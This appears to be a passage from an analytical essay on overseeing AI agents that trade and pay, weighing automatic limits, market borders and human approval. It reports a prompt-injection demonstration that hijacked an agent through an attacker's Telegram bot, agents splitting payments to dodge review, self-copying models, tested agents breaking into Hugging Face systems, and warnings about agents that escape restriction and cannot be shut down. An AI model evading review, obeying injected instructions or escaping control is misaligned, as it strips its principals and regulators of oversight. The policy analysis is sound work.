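Some people would let agents trade freely under automatic controls. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, goes furthest, proposing that agents hold assets and trade as economic peers of humans on blockchains that anyone can join. The best argument for automatic controls, which doesn't depend on that proposal, is that a program checks the ten-thousandth payment as carefully as the first, while human approval can cost nearly a fifth of a $0.30 purchase. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, add that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They argue that where payments are final and nobody runs the market, the infrastructure itself has to enforce spending caps and rate limits.

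Others would allow machine-speed trade only behind a controlled border with the rest of the economy. Nobody yet knows how large agent markets behave, so it makes sense to let them fail where failure does little damage. A border also gives people less to check. If agents make a million trades inside it and only a thousand deliveries or payments leave, people can concentrate on the thousand.

The third position keeps human approval for anything consequential, such as the irreversible or high-value transactions that Reid and colleagues single out. One mistaken $50,000 trade costs more than 160,000 bad purchases at $0.30 each. People who skim small requests seem more willing to object when they are judging a whole plan, and requiring their approval makes someone answerable for the decision.

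#### Cost and volume

Human approval works only while consequential deals are rare. A thousand agents can make 60,000 payments in ten minutes. At that rate, if one payment in a thousand needs approval and a proper review takes ten minutes, the market needs 60 reviewers working without a break. The approval threshold also has to apply to totals, or an agent could avoid review by splitting a $50,000 purchase into 500 payments of $100. Approvals would also back up at a border between the agent market and the rest of the economy if enough trade crossed it.

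The DeepMind team proposes that automated overseers watch every trade, a second automated layer place temporary holds on suspicious ones, and human experts decide only the hardest cases. Because the holds apply only to suspicious trades, they would delay honest traders much less than a clearance period for every trade. But automated overseers, like human ones, can miss a bad deal that looks like an ordinary purchase.

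#### Careful agents against fast ones

Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents will take business from careful ones. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but buyers would have to value the certificates. A spending cap in a wallet takes almost no time to check and hardly puts anyone at a disadvantage. Human approval does, because an agent that waits ten minutes for its principal will lose every bargain that a rival can take in two seconds.

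This disadvantage disappears if everyone has to wait. In a market that collects offers for ten minutes before choosing among them, an agent that asks its principal can still win. That is a good reason to put delays in the market's rules instead of leaving them to each principal, at least for purchases large enough to justify the wait.

Haste can also harm buyers. In the *BazaarBench* simulation, Wang and colleagues found that 14% of tested buyers' completed purchases involved a failure by the seller when the agents had ordinary instructions, and 19% when they had deadlines. In 161 of the 170 affected purchases under deadlines, the seller had also promised the item to somebody else. A platform could catch most of these by comparing promises during a short clearance period. The evidence is modest, because the failure rate didn't rise under deadlines in one of the three markets.

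#### Trade that moves elsewhere

Any rule that makes trade slower or more expensive gives traders a reason to move elsewhere, as Sweden's tax did. Strict approval rules are the most likely to drive trade away, and cheap automatic limits the least likely. Tomašev and colleagues call for common minimum standards across countries so that no place becomes a haven for dangerous agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of outlawing trade with unregistered agents. That would give honest companies a reason to stay, but regulators would have to be able to detect the trade.

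An agent can also leave a supervised market without its principal deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, would have blocked this, but it would also have prevented the agent from dealing with new sellers on its own.

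### Agents nobody can stop

The most extreme case is an agent that cannot be confined to any market. In the IC3 survey, first published in June 2026 and revised in August, Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may control crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. A year earlier, Marino and Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) that cryptocurrency's particular properties could create new kinds of harm once agents can use it.

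The law offers limited help. US rules on virtual currency mostly regulate businesses that exchange or administer it, so enforcement happens mostly where people convert it into ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends only crypto may never convert it, and if no person directs its transactions, it is unclear who counts as the operator. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that regulators who wrote the crypto rules didn't anticipate software transacting with no human involved.

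The survey doesn't claim that such agents exist. It cites tests in which models made a live copy of themselves on the same machine, but reports that they still can't copy themselves onto outside computers, partly because they struggle with identity checks. The tests behind that second finding date from 2025, and agents that OpenAI was testing have since broken into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking in is different from renting a server and running a copy there, but it makes the finding less reassuring. Most agents sold as independent traders may not be independent. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading*, a separate IC3 study of more than 1,900 projects found no clear evidence that most AI agent platforms trade autonomously.

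An agent without an owner would still depend on companies that can refuse to serve it. It has to run on somebody's computers and pay for them, most likely in stablecoins. Circle and Tether, the main issuers, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could switch to a currency that no issuer controls, but it would then face unstable prices and need a computing provider that accepts the currency. A freeze also requires somebody to identify the wallet first, which can take days, and an agent can move its money to a new wallet in seconds.
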